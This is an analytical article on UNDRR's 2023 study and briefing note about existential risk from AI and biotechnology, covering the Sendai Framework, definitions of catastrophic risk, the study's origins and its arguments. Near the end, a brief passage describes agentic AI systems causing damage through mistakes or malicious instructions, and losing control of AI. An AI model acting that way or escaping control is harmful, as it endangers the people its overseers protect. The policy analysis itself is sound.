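# UNDRR's engagement with existential risk and rapid technological change

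## UNDRR, the Sendai Framework and the meaning of existential risk

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) is the part of the UN Secretariat that helps governments prevent floods, earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents from becoming disasters, or at least reduce the deaths when they do. In 2023 it released two publications about disasters that could kill a large share of humanity or all of it. The first, *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (UNDRR, 2023), is a commissioned study of artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology. It places existential risk within the scope of the Sendai Framework, the agreement on disaster risk that UN member states reached in 2015. The second, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), is a briefing note that examines which hazards already on UNDRR's reference list could cause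 deaths on that scale. Its seven authors came from UNDRR, the International Science Council, two British universities and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva non-profit that works on global catastrophic risk within the UN system.

Neither text obliged any government or company to do anything. Some of the reasons lie in the office that published them.

### What UNDRR can and cannot do

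The UN created UNDRR in 1999 as the secretariat for a programme called the International Strategy for Disaster Reduction. A Special Representative of the UN Secretary-General heads the office, which has its headquarters in Geneva. According to UNDRR, it has five regional offices, in Bangkok, Nairobi, Brussels, Cairo and Panama, and belongs to more than 50 UN country teams, each of which coordinates the work of UN agencies in one country.

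UNDRR's current tasks come from paragraph 48(c) of the UN General Assembly's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2015). The office is to review progress periodically, write practical guidance with states, support countries in drawing up national plans, train people and spread information about disaster risk. It is also to convene the Global Platform, the forum where governments and practitioners discuss disaster risk every two or three years. The 2022 session in Bali drew 3,000 people in person and 1,500 online, according to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. An organisation with an unfamiliar idea can get a hearing there, which is useful in a field where most officials are occupied with earthquakes and storms.

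UNDRR also monitors progress, though more by recording what governments report than by inspecting what they do. Governments enter their own figures into an online system, the Sendai Framework monitor, and the Secretary-General's progress reports draw on those figures (United Nations, 2019). A working group of experts nominated by states drew up the rules for the figures. Its report, the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016), lets each country use a national method of calculation and decide which pieces of critical infrastructure to count. States can also review one another's performance, but the Framework calls such reviews "voluntary and self-initiated".

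Paragraph 48(c) does not let UNDRR regulate companies, inspect laboratories or penalise governments that neglect their own plans. The Framework gives each state the primary responsibility for preventing and reducing disaster risk. A minister who fully agreed with the 2023 study would still have had to act through national law or through one of the few international bodies with more power than UNDRR. Sundaram and Mani (2025) cite earlier research which found that international law covers several of the relevant hazards, but that the institutions in charge often lack clear means of enforcement. UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned their review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, to inform the briefing note. Both reviewers also co-wrote the note, so the review is more useful for explaining the note's reasoning than for testing it.

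### The Sendai Framework

The Sendai Framework is the third UN agreement on disasters, after the Yokohama Strategy of 1994 and the Hyogo Framework of 2005. States adopted it in March 2015 in Sendai, a Japanese city still recovering from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and the General Assembly endorsed it that June. It is not a treaty. It lists activities that states and organisations "should implement", as appropriate, within their capacities and in line with their national laws, and almost every operative sentence has a similar qualifier.

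It groups these activities under four priorities:

1. Understanding disaster risk.
2. Strengthening disaster risk governance, meaning the institutions, laws and plans through which a country manages the risk.
3. Investing in disaster risk reduction for resilience.
4. Preparing for effective response, and using recovery to "Build Back Better".

Seven global targets accompany the priorities. Four call for fewer deaths, fewer people affected, less direct economic loss relative to world output, and less damage to critical infrastructure and basic services by 2030. The other three call for more countries to have disaster risk reduction strategies by 2020, and for more international support for developing countries and wider access to early warnings and risk information by 2030. UNDRR's *What is the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction?* describes the 38 indicators used to measure progress.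 Progress has been mixed. Delegates at a UN meeting in May 2023 heard that only two of the seven targets were improving, according to *High-Level Meeting on the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023), a report by IISD, an institute that covers UN negotiations. *From Risk to Resilience*, a later article from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA), reported that the global disaster mortality rate had fallen by nearly half.

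The loss targets suit hazards that occur often enough to show up in the statistics. The target for deaths is a lower average yearly rate per 100,000 people in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015. If a country made a civilisation-ending pandemic ten times less likely, its figures for deaths, people affected, economic loss and damage would not change, because no such pandemic has happened and so none is counted in the average. A government guided by these four figures has no reason to spend money on reducing that risk, however large it may be.

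The Framework's scope, however, is separate from its targets, and it is wide. Paragraph 15 covers disasters that are "small-scale and large-scale, frequent and infrequent, sudden and slow-onset", caused by "natural or man-made hazards" as well as "related environmental, technological and biological ...". The 2023 study bases its claim about existential risk on this scope. IISD describes the wording as a significant broadening of the field. That is fair for the agreement as a whole, but the Hyogo Framework's definition of a hazard, which the Sendai text reprints in a footnote, already included technological hazards.

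The 2016 working group defined a large-scale disaster as one that affects a society and requires national or international assistance. The definition sets no upper limit, so it could include a global catastrophe. But it assumes that someone outside the affected area can help, and in the worst cases no one could. The group classified disasters as frequent or infrequent according to the hazard's probability and "return period", the average interval between occurrences. Engineers can estimate this interval for river floods from past cases, but they have no such record for an event that has never occurred.

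The Framework ends in 2030, at the same time as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Governments will have to negotiate any successor.

### Which documents carry weight

UN texts on the same subject can look alike and differ greatly in standing. What matters is who answers for the wording.

A thematic study has the least authority of the kinds of document discussed here. The Simon Institute wrote the one on existential risk at UNDRR's request, and UNDRR posted it with other submissions on the website of the Sendai Framework's 2022–2023 midterm review. UNDRR's name on the page shows that the office thought the material worth publishing, but no government had to approve any of it. The briefing note has much the same authority.

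A report that UNDRR issues as its own account of a process ranks higher than a submission to that process. UNDRR's *Report of the Midterm Review of the Implementation of the Sendai Framework* summarises the lessons and recommendations of a long review by states and other participants. If an idea from a submission appears in this report, UNDRR has chosen to put it before governments, which may still ignore it.

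The Global Platform usually ends with a chair's summary, in which the chair, often the host government, describes what participants discussed and where they seemed to agree. The summary may go on to other UN bodies, as the 2017 summary did when it went to the UN's yearly forum on sustainable development. A point can enter a summary because several speakers raised it, and delegations do not negotiate the wording as they do with a declaration. A summary is therefore good evidence that a subject came up but poor evidence that any particular state has accepted it.

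A declaration adopted by governments carries the most weight, so its wording is hard to agree on. For the midterm review, diplomats started from a "zero draft", the United Nations' *Political declaration of the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023), circulated on 6 March 2023. The General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 18 May, according to the UN's voting records for the UN General Assembly's *Political declaration of the High-Level Midterm Review* (2023). Even so, the declaration is a political commitment and creates no legal duty. Adoption without a vote also does not mean that every government supports every paragraph. The United States had joined the consensus on the Sendai Framework itself, but at the last session of the working group on terminology, in November 2016, it dissociated itself from certain paragraphs, including those on financing, international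 cooperation and technology transfer.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster specialists break disaster risk into parts instead of attributing disasters to nature alone, and the briefing note uses the same breakdown.

A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may harm people, property, the economy or the environment. Exposure is the presence of people, housing, infrastructure and other assets in places a hazard can reach. Vulnerability covers the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets easier to harm.

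When a river floods, the rising water is the hazard. If it spreads over an empty meadow, almost nothing is exposed and there is no disaster. If a village stands on the meadow, its people and buildings are exposed, and the harm depends on how vulnerable they are. Unfired brick houses dissolve in water that concrete houses withstand, and people who cannot walk far or who get no warning may drown when others leave in time. The same flood can therefore be a nuisance in one town and a calamity in the next. The states' experts add a fourth term, capacity, for the strengths a community can call on, such as boats, savings and a working fire brigade. They define disaster risk as the potential loss over a given period, as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity.

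The states' experts also excluded the occurrence or risk of armed conflict from their definition of "hazard". Stauffer and colleagues adopt the main sentence of that definition, but one of their leading examples of a global catastrophic risk is nuclear war, which the experts' definition excludes.

### Global catastrophic and existential risk

The UN had no agreed definitions for the two largest categories, so the note draws on academic writing. It defines global catastrophic risks as events that could lead to widespread disaster beyond the collective power of governments and the private sector to control. Such an event could kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population or alter the future course of humanity, but recovery remains possible. Existential risks are events that could cause, directly or indirectly, "the extinction of humanity or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide".

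The second definition is narrower than the original. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", also counted outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life, such as humanity surviving but never being able to develop further. The note leaves that case out unless society has also collapsed. The narrower definition suits a disaster agency, which already has the vocabulary for collapse and mass death but no obvious way to discuss lost potential.

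The relationship between the two categories is less settled. Sundaram and Mani describe existential risks as the most extreme subset of global catastrophic risks. The note's wording does not quite fit this description, because it reserves "global catastrophic" for events from which recovery is possible, which excludes extinction. The note mostly discusses the two together.

The paper calls the 10 per cent threshold "an arbitrary value" that researchers have widely adopted as shorthand for the scale they have in mind. Sundaram and Mani trace how it arose. An early definition, by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation raised it to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed at least a quarter, together with severe disruption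 of critical systems such as food, to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those that people have lived through.

The note compares its threshold with COVID-19, which it says killed 6 to 20 million people, "around 0.1 per cent" of the world's population. It concludes that a global catastrophe would have a death toll or impacts "at least 100 times larger". For deaths, this is only partly correct. Ten per cent of 8 billion people is 800 million, which is 133 times the low estimate and 40 times the high one. The factor of 100 holds only if COVID-19 killed 8 million people (0.1 per cent of the population) or fewer; 20 million would be 0.25 per cent. On Kemp's threshold of a quarter of the population, or 2 billion deaths, "at least 100 times" would have been correct across the whole range.

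The pandemic falls short of the threshold with or without the slip. Even the 1918 influenza, at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed 5.4 per cent of the people then alive, roughly half the threshold. Under the older standard of 10 million deaths, however, COVID-19 was a global catastrophe by the note's upper estimate but not by its lower one.

Another weakness, which the note acknowledges, is that the definition doesn't specify a period over which deaths are counted. A pandemic that killed 800 million people in two years would meet it, and a decline in harvests that killed as many over sixty years apparently would too.

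## How the 2023 study was commissioned

Seven years after states adopted the Sendai Framework, most disaster agencies still planned mainly for natural hazards such as floods, storms and earthquakes. UNDRR had been trying to broaden this focus since at least early 2020, though its first attempts included little about AI.

UNDRR wrote its *GAR 2022 Concept Note* in February 2020, a month before the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. The note is a plan for the next Global Assessment Report, the office's periodic survey of disaster risk. It focuses on sudden shifts in ecosystems or societies that cause problems elsewhere. It refers to planetary boundaries, the limits of environmental damage beyond which scientists expect the Earth's natural systems to become less stable, and cites estimates that put the cost of unchecked climate change at "potentially infinite".

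The pandemic then gave officials an example they had all lived through. In a 2022 post reviewing its first year, the Simon Institute, which later wrote the study, called COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine "a blessing in disguise" for its work, because officials could now picture how things might get worse. Before that, it reported, many had asked why they should worry about unlikely events when so much that was already happening seemed dangerous.

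### The Secretary-General's report

In 2021 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, published *Our Common Agenda*, a report with 69 proposals for international cooperation. In a passage that Stauffer and colleagues reprint, he writes that nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to cause its own extinction. He adds that technological advances, climate change and diseases that pass from animals to people have made extreme, catastrophic or even existential risks likely on several fronts at once. He concludes that an effort is warranted "to better define and identify the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks ...".

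The passage does not assign the task to a specific agency. UNDRR cited *Our Common Agenda* when it prepared its 2022 Global Platform, and Stauffer and colleagues present their briefing note partly as a response to Guterres's call.

According to the Simon Institute, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and staff of two research and advocacy organisations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, helped introduce the concept of existential risk into *Our Common Agenda* through personal contacts in the Secretary-General's office. Two CSER researchers later co-wrote the briefing note. If the institute's account is right, a small group of researchers helped to create the UN mandate that some of their colleagues then cited. Such lobbying is ordinary at the UN, but it means that *Our Common Agenda* and the later UNDRR publications are not evidence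 of separate institutions independently reaching the same concern.

### The Global Assessment Report of 2022

UNDRR's *Our World at Risk* (2022), the Global Assessment Report that the office had planned two years earlier, came out that April. UN News (2022) reported its warning that the world could face 1.5 disasters a day by 2030, or about 550 a year. This forecast covers only the number of disasters, so a catastrophe that ended civilisation would count as one.

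The report's broader message was closer to the subject of the later study. Amina Mohammed, the UN Deputy Secretary-General, summarised it for ministers in May 2022. She told them that "doing more of the same will not be enough" and called for changes in what financial and governance systems value and in how they deal with systemic risk, which spreads from one system to another (UNDRR, *Remarks at Ministerial Roundtable*, 2022).

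UNDRR's background paper *The need for a new narrative* (2022) argues that ordinary risk assessment does not suit existential threats. An official deciding whether to raise a flood wall can compare the cost with the damage it would probably prevent, and may reasonably decide that the last half-metre is not worth the money. The paper holds that nobody should trade an existential risk against other goals in this way, and that decision-makers already do so without admitting it whenever they let business continue as usual. It suggests fixed limits, or a version of the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a grave danger before they have full proof of it. Under either approach, a ministry that spends its budget on one existential threat has less for the next, so it still needs some way to compare them.

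*Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries*, a background paper written about a year into the pandemic, lists twelve possible global catastrophes, from asteroids to totalitarian government. It names AI under unintended consequences and biotechnology under hostile acts. It then describes four futures, which combine high or low catastrophic risk with planetary boundaries that humanity has or has not crossed. Three of the four set back global development targets, and without a change of policy, two of those three move towards the worst, "Global Collapse". Because the scenarios place all twelve dangers on a single scale, they do not distinguish badly governed technologies from natural hazards such as comets. However, the paper recommends that the successor to the Sendai Framework include suitable targets, which the current loss figures do not provide.

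Researchers around UNDRR had therefore put catastrophic risk on paper, and AI on a list, before the office asked for a study of either.

### The meeting in Bali

The seventh Global Platform met in Bali in May 2022 and held a plenary session titled "Beyond natural hazards" on 26 May. UNDRR's description of the session, *Midterm Review Plenary 2*, is the clearest evidence of what the office thought at the time. In it, UNDRR complains that approaches to disaster risk often remain limited to natural hazards and "blind to the full range of global catastrophic or existential risk scenarios". The office bases the session on paragraph 15 of the Sendai Framework, the clause on scope that the 2023 study would also use, and asks speakers which hazards current policies leave out. The description mentions rapid changes in technology but does not name AI or synthetic biology (the design or redesign of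 living things).

Dwikorita Karnawati, the head of Indonesia's meteorological agency, co-chaired the session with UNDRR's head, Mami Mizutori. According to IISD's *Summary of the Seventh Session of the Global Platform* (2022), Karnawati told delegates that disaster risk reduction needed approaches for the full range of global catastrophic disasters. Most of the governments that spoke after her discussed more familiar matters, such as early warning, local responders and the needs of small islands. In another plenary, the Philippines used the phrase "existential threat" to describe the climate emergency.

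A Cambridge researcher brought AI into the record. Rios Rojas (2022), in *Statement from Clarissa Rios Rojas on behalf of CSER*, told the plenary that, coming from Peru, she knew that risks from AI or genetic engineering were not a priority in the global south. She argued that if poorer countries ignored these risks now, their voices would be absent when others decided how to regulate them. Her example was Gato, a model released days earlier by the AI company DeepMind, which could perform about 600 different tasks. She said that some scientists saw it as a step towards AI with human-level abilities in all areas, while others disagreed. IISD's one-sentence summary of her speech leaves out the disagreement. She also asked delegates to support a scientific advisory board for the Biological Weapons Convention, which had a staff of three.

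Maxime Stauffer, co-head of the Simon Institute, also spoke in Bali. The institute says he delivered two statements on risks from emerging technologies. IISD, whose coverage UNDRR funded, confirms that the institute spoke in the "Beyond natural hazards" plenary but does not report its remarks separately. It summarises the remarks of ten organisations, including the institute, in two sentences about sharing information, breaking down silos and building capacity, neither of which mentions technology.

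The outcome document, a co-chairs' summary titled *Bali Agenda for Resilience* (UNDRR, 2022), took up little beyond the general point. Paragraph 12 notes that understanding of "emerging and future hazards" remains limited and that government policies are largely reactive. Paragraph 17 calls for better assessment of biological, environmental and technological hazards, "including those related to frontier risks", without defining the term. Paragraphs 1 to 49 do not mention AI, synthetic biology or existential risk.

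Stauffer, Rios Rojas, Karnawati or the UNDRR staff who had written the session's description may have helped to get "frontier risks" into the text. A summary of this kind does not show who contributed which phrase, and the wording is too vague to count as an endorsement of anything the institute was asking for.

### The request, the delivery and the money

The Simon Institute says that UNDRR asked for the study and that the institute delivered the text "a few months" after the Bali meeting, which would mean the second half of 2022. The institute gives no exact date and does not name the official who made the request.

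UNDRR's catalogue page dates the 61-page study to 2023 and carries the note "last checked: 17 March 2023". UNDRR's report on the midterm review, published in March 2023, already referred to the study.

The briefing note was published after the study, but work on it began before the study came out. Stauffer and colleagues held their first expert consultation on 9 September 2022, perhaps before the institute had handed over the study. UNDRR joined work on the note without waiting to see how readers received the study.

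The catalogue page names no author and lists UNDRR as the source, so the main evidence that the Simon Institute wrote the study is the institute's own claim. *New Technology vs Disaster Risk Reduction* (2023), from the international research programme Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR), provides some outside support. It records that Stauffer gave a presentation under the study's exact title at an online IRDR workshop on 4 May 2023, which had UNDRR among its supporters. Jenty Kirsch-Wood, UNDRR's head of global risk management and reporting, opened the workshop, and her office is unlikely to have let him present someone else's work as his own.

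Who paid for the study is unknown. Neither the institute's account nor UNDRR's catalogue page mentions a contract, a fee or a donor, and UNDRR's directory entry for the institute does not mention a commission. "Commissioned" can therefore be taken to mean only that UNDRR asked for the work. According to the briefing note, the Simon Institute funded the note's literature review and expert survey. The institute may also have paid for the study, but its funding of work for the note does not prove that it did.

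Who paid for the study matters because UNDRR has many demands on its budget, so paying a fee would suggest that it had chosen this subject over others. If the institute or its donors paid, UNDRR risked little beyond its reputation and some staff time.

The Simon Institute, which wrote the study, was a very small organisation. When it published its review of 2021–22, it had one full-time employee, and Stauffer gave it at most 60 per cent of his time because the University of Geneva paid his salary. It had received about 144,000 Swiss francs in its first year. It was applying for larger grants from funds linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, so it may have had more staff by the time it wrote the study. In the same review, it told potential donors that research was not its main focus and that it always worked with subject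 experts when making policy recommendations. Within about a year, UNDRR had published the institute's 61-page study, which contained 30 strategies for governing AI and biotechnology.

### Who brought the subject to UNDRR

The Simon Institute says that it "took a leading role" in calling for attention to emerging technologies during the Sendai review. A commenter in an online discussion credits UNDRR's interest in existential risk largely to James Throup of ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and Virginia Murray, a professor who has worked at the UK Health Security Agency. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the subject's success, and neither cites a UNDRR document to confirm its claim.

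The two accounts also differ in subject, since the comment is about existential risk in general and the institute's claim is about AI and biotechnology. Both could be true if Murray and Throup persuaded UNDRR to think about extinction and Stauffer persuaded it to think about AI.

The institute has more evidence on its side, though much of it comes from the institute itself. Its 2022 review describes a two-day online workshop for about thirty people, half of them existential risk researchers and half officials from international organisations. According to the review, UNDRR and the International Science Council both expressed interest afterwards in better understanding global catastrophic risks. The institute wrote this before it delivered the study, so it was not changing its account to explain a later success. However, it was asking donors for about four million dollars at the time, which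 gave it a strong incentive to describe its influence generously.

Even on this account, the institute shares the credit with CSER's Rios Rojas, who had the idea for the workshop and approached the institute for help. She later raised AI and synthetic biology in the Bali plenary where Stauffer also spoke. UNDRR's description of that plenary used the term "existential risk" before either of them spoke. The workshop may have influenced that wording, but UNDRR was interested in systemic risk before the institute began work in 2021.

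Sundaram and Mani later thanked Murray and Stauffer, but not Throup, for help with the review they prepared for UNDRR and the International Science Council. The acknowledgement shows who helped with that review, but gives little indication of who first raised the subject years earlier.

The study probably had no single originator. UNDRR staff were already looking for ways to get governments to use the Sendai Framework's full scope, and several researchers, many of whom knew one another, suggested catastrophic risk as a way to do so. The Simon Institute's most distinctive contribution was probably the focus on AI and biotechnology, since it wrote about those subjects when UNDRR gave it the chance.

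### UNDRR's name on an outside text

The study appears on a UNDRR website with UNDRR listed as its source and no author named, so a reader could easily take it for the agency's position. The briefing note carries a disclaimer common in UN publications, which states that country names and borders imply no UN opinion on any territory's legal status and that mentioning a company does not endorse it. The disclaimer does not distance the UN from the argument, and UNDRR used the same wording about borders in its own flagship report, *Our World at Risk*. The study's catalogue page has no disclaimer.

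The study was a submission to the midterm review, so it did not commit UNDRR to any of the 30 strategies it contained, and states had no vote on them.

The arrangement let UNDRR put a contentious subject in front of governments without having to defend each sentence as its own, and it gave the institute a UN imprint. The institute understood the value of that imprint, having described the UN in its 2022 review as "a source of symbolism with some agenda-setting and policy design power". It had also told supporters that it adapted its language to each UN body, because talk of existential risk often put off officials who wanted to hear about progress. The study's subtitle, "Advancing risk informed development", is in UNDRR's vocabulary. The study's arguments came from an organisation that existed to promote the reduction of existential risk, which does not make them wrong but does mean they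 are not the findings of a neutral inquiry.

At the May 2023 workshop, the two organisations presented different messages. According to IRDR, Kirsch-Wood said that new technology offers opportunities to reduce disaster risk but also creates new risks. It was Stauffer who argued that AI could escalate into an existential risk.

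## What the study said about AI and synthetic biology

According to UNDRR's abstract of the study, technological development is making a worst-case global disaster more likely. New technologies do harm through unintended effects, accidents and misuse, and the people who govern them are finding it harder to keep up. The study's remedy, reflected in its subtitle, "Advancing risk-informed development", is for countries to count the risks that their own development creates. UNDRR names biotechnology and AI as the study's two concerns. Within biotechnology, synthetic biology matters most to the argument because it could let someone make a more dangerous disease than any found in nature.

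Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert, the two heads of the Simon Institute, argued the case more fully in public in 2023. In May, Stauffer gave a talk on the study that was mostly about AI. In November, Seifert co-wrote a commentary on engineered pandemics that covers much of the same ground but does not mention the study.

### A growing risk

According to the abstract, there is "growing evidence" that an existential risk is "increasingly likely". The abstract gives no figure, and the phrase means only that the risk is rising, not necessarily that it is high. If the yearly chance of extinction doubled from one in a million to two in a million, it would still be remote, whereas a doubling from one in 200 to one in 100 would be an emergency.

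The level matters because the abstract then compares risks with benefits. UNDRR writes that in the past the risks of emerging technologies were often small compared with their benefits, and "that is no longer the case". If a technology had a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, it would cause 800,000 deaths a year on average, which would justify severe limits even on something very useful. At one in a million, the average would be 8,000, and a government might reasonably settle for cheap precautions. UNDRR's 2022 background paper had rejected this kind of trade-off for existential threats, but anyone who says that risks are no longer small compared with benefits has already started to weigh one against the other.

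A later assessment for the United States government partly supports the claim that the risk is rising. In 2022 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security and the federal disaster agency, FEMA, to assess global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. They gave the work to a research centre run by RAND, an American policy institute. RAND (2024) examined AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It found that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. The increase came from human activity, since the risks from space and volcanoes were steady or falling. For AI, however, RAND thought the uncertainties were too large to say with any confidence how much the risk was changing. The Simon Institute's abstract is worded with more certainty about AI, although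 the institute had at least a year's less evidence.

Companies, laboratories and governments decide what to build and how carefully to build it, so "driven by technological development" is also a loose description of the cause. In *Existential threats beyond the bomb*, Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest (2023) more specifically blame technology companies that cut corners, for example by screening DNA orders badly or failing to monitor the training of large AI models. Their claim is more useful to an official because it identifies someone who could behave differently.

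### How useful technologies do harm

According to the abstract, new technologies "usually have unintended effects, often cause harm accidentally, and are sometimes misused". These are different kinds of failure. A social media company may train a system to show people whatever holds their attention, and find that angry rumours hold it best. The system works as designed, and the harm is an unintended effect. If a laboratory worker tears a glove and carries a virus home, that is an accident. Misuse is when someone takes a working technology and uses it to hurt people.

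Accidents, malicious use and unintended effects each call for different precautions. Better gloves and air filters help prevent laboratory accidents, while background checks might stop a researcher from stealing a sample. Unintended effects are the hardest for a regulator to deal with because they can occur even when everyone follows the rules. Public discussion of AI has concentrated on accidents and malicious use, which are more vivid dangers, so it is good that the study's abstract puts unintended effects first.

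"Usually", "often" and "sometimes" describe how frequently technologies cause harm of any size, and the ranking may not hold for catastrophes. A person who wants to start a pandemic will look for the deadliest and most contagious pathogen available, while an accident releases whatever the laboratory was holding. But laboratories handle pathogens every day, and very few people want to kill millions. Deciding whether to fund containment or screening would require knowing which consideration matters more, and there is no estimate of this in the abstract.

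### Governance that waits for the disaster

In his May 2023 talk, as IRDR summarised it, Stauffer called reactive governance "the core vulnerability". Companies release new technology, researchers take years to work out its risks to people, and parliaments regulate it only after that. With cars and seat belts, many people died because of this delay, but cars eventually became safer. A disaster with few or no survivors would leave no chance to improve the law afterwards.

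Stauffer put the argument in his audience's terms, with technology as the source of the hazard and slow government as the vulnerability. The fit is slightly odd because disaster specialists normally look for vulnerability among the people who get hurt, such as those living in houses of unfired brick. Stauffer placed it with legislators and regulators, often in countries far from most of the people at risk. According to the Simon Institute, he made a similar point at a UN meeting later that month, saying that technological risks often originate locally, in the global north, but that every country can be exposed to them.

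At the same meeting he went further, saying that research from around the world shows democracies, autocracies and international organisations only change their budgets in response to disasters. "Only" is too strong. The American law behind RAND's assessment covers asteroids and supervolcanoes, neither of which had recently killed large numbers of people, although Congress passed it during a pandemic. In 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms before the technique had caused any known harm. Their agreement shows that precautions can come before a disaster when the people doing the work want them, though the rules cost too little to refute a claim about budgets.

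The Global Challenges Foundation makes the same complaint about slowness in its *Conclusion* to a 2026 report, citing the political scientist Denise Garcia's view that diplomacy and regulation remain too slow and fragmented to keep up with technological change. Her example, the rapid integration of AI into military command and control, is more concrete than anything in the 2023 abstract. The foundation exists to draw attention to global catastrophic risks, so its agreement with the Simon Institute is not surprising.

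Risk-informed development is meant to shorten the delay. A ministry that subsidises a new biotechnology park would fund containment and inspection in the same budget, rather than after a leak. Disaster planners have long used similar reasoning to object to new housing on flood plains, and the Simon Institute points out that the Sendai Framework aims to prevent new risks as well as reduce existing ones. The UN Development Programme's *Development at Risk* (2025) has since covered the connection between development and risk more broadly, with technological transformation as one of several simultaneous changes, alongside shifts in population, the economy and geopolitics and the crossing of planetary boundaries.

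Development also protects people. Leaving a flood plain empty does little to reduce anyone's safety, but a country that delays biotechnology may delay the vaccine it needs in the next natural pandemic. RAND lists a failure to advance human development among the factors that raise catastrophic risk, because it threatens the stability of societies. Accounting for the risks of development may therefore mean funding some parts, such as vaccines and disease surveillance, sooner than others, rather than slowing development down. In May 2023, Stauffer said that AI could help countries meet the Sustainable Development Goals and that governments should account for its risks as they pursued those goals.

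### AI and the use of knowledge

In his talk, Stauffer described how AI could lead to catastrophe by changing how information spreads and how people use it, rather than by turning on its makers. People use language to produce and exchange knowledge, and societies need shared knowledge to act and coordinate. If governance fails to keep up with the changes AI brings, he argued, the result may "escalate into an existential risk". He also said that rapid technological change could worsen other drivers of existential risk, such as nuclear power and biotechnology. IRDR's summary says "nuclear power", though nuclear weapons would fit the argument better.

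In an epidemic, for example, health officials might publish advice about a new disease while AI systems produce thousands of convincing but false alternatives, some of them under the officials' names. People might stop believing any of it, fewer would accept a vaccine, and neighbouring governments would quarrel over figures they no longer trusted. More people would die as a result. Each step is plausible, and several happened during COVID-19 without much help from AI. But AI would only worsen the response to a disease that was already killing people. An argument that this could lead to extinction or permanent collapse must still identify a hazard capable of causing it.

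Other researchers were working on the same idea when the Simon Institute wrote the study. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) proposed that AI which already existed, or soon would, could make other existential risks more likely. It focused on how AI affects the balance of power and the security of information. Much of the earlier literature was about the possibility that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with human-level abilities in all areas, would pursue goals of its own. The paper showed that someone could worry about existential risk without expecting such a system. It presented its proposal as a hypothesis, supported by a map of possible causes and effects, and did not estimate the probability of any chain of events in the map.

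This kind of argument suits a disaster agency, because officials who would dismiss a story about hostile machines already know what happens when people ignore an evacuation order. Its drawback is that the hazard is hard to measure. A hydrologist can measure a river's height and say when it will flood a town, but there is no agreed measure of a society's ability to recognise the truth, or of the level at which its decline becomes dangerous. Without one, a government can't tell whether its precautions are working. Stauffer and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in the briefing note by treating AI as a process that transforms other hazards.

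Stauffer's focus on language when he spoke in May 2023 may reflect what his listeners had been reading in the news as much as what he had written the year before. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, around the time the institute delivered the study or soon afterwards. In its concept note for the workshop, IRDR gave the chatbot's launch as one reason for growing concern about technology.

The study describes AI as it was in 2022 and 2023. A chatbot can do harm mainly through the people who read its answers, so an account of how people use information covers most of what can go wrong. AI companies have since turned towards systems that carry out tasks themselves with less supervision. If such a system makes a mistake or someone gives it a malicious instruction, it can cause damage without first deceiving a reader. Losing control of AI is therefore a danger in itself, not only a problem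 of how a society handles knowledge.

The 2026 report from the Global Challenges Foundation describes a more direct military route than the one in Stauffer's talk, though Stauffer's is still possible. Wilfred Wan, one of the report's contributors, observes that states are tying nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities more closely together, including in cyberspace and outer space. This blurs the thresholds that commanders rely on, so a misperception or technical failure could set off an unintended and even nuclear escalation. With AI inside military command, as Garcia describes, such a failure might start in software and be over before there was time for public debate about the facts.

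### DNA synthesis and engineered pandemics

The route is easier to follow for biotechnology, because a pathogen can spread around the world without the technology that made it. Seifert and colleagues describe a route that starts with DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order, which researchers use to develop medicines and crops. In 2023, a few companies dominated the market, and most of them voluntarily screened their customers and orders, which allows a company to refuse an order for part of a dangerous virus.

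Benchtop synthesisers weaken that check. A laboratory that owns one can print DNA itself without sending the sequence to a supplier, so outsiders find it harder to see what it is making. Seifert and colleagues add that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could supply expertise that a less skilled person lacks, and that robots could automate some of the steps. They argue that together these developments could "significantly lower the barrier" to engineering pathogens that cause pandemics worse than COVID-19.

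The study compares synthetic biology with nuclear weapons, which it treats as the first man-made threat of a global catastrophe. Building a nuclear bomb requires vast industrial facilities, so the technology has mostly stayed with governments, which other governments can monitor and threaten with retaliation. Deterrence would be much less effective if small groups could build a comparable weapon out of DNA, because a state would first have to find out who had released the disease, and the people responsible might not care about retaliation.

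The argument is weakest on the steps between obtaining a strand of DNA and causing a pandemic. Someone has to choose a sequence that will work, turn it into a living virus, grow enough of it and release it without being caught or killed. To be worse than COVID-19, the virus must also spread well between people, which is difficult to test in secret. Published instructions do not replace the manual skill that laboratory workers take years to acquire. Seifert and colleagues give good reasons to think that the first obstacle is shrinking, but they say less about the others and don't estimate how many people could overcome them all. They are forecasting how equipment and AI tools will develop, and their argument doesn't depend on any past attack.

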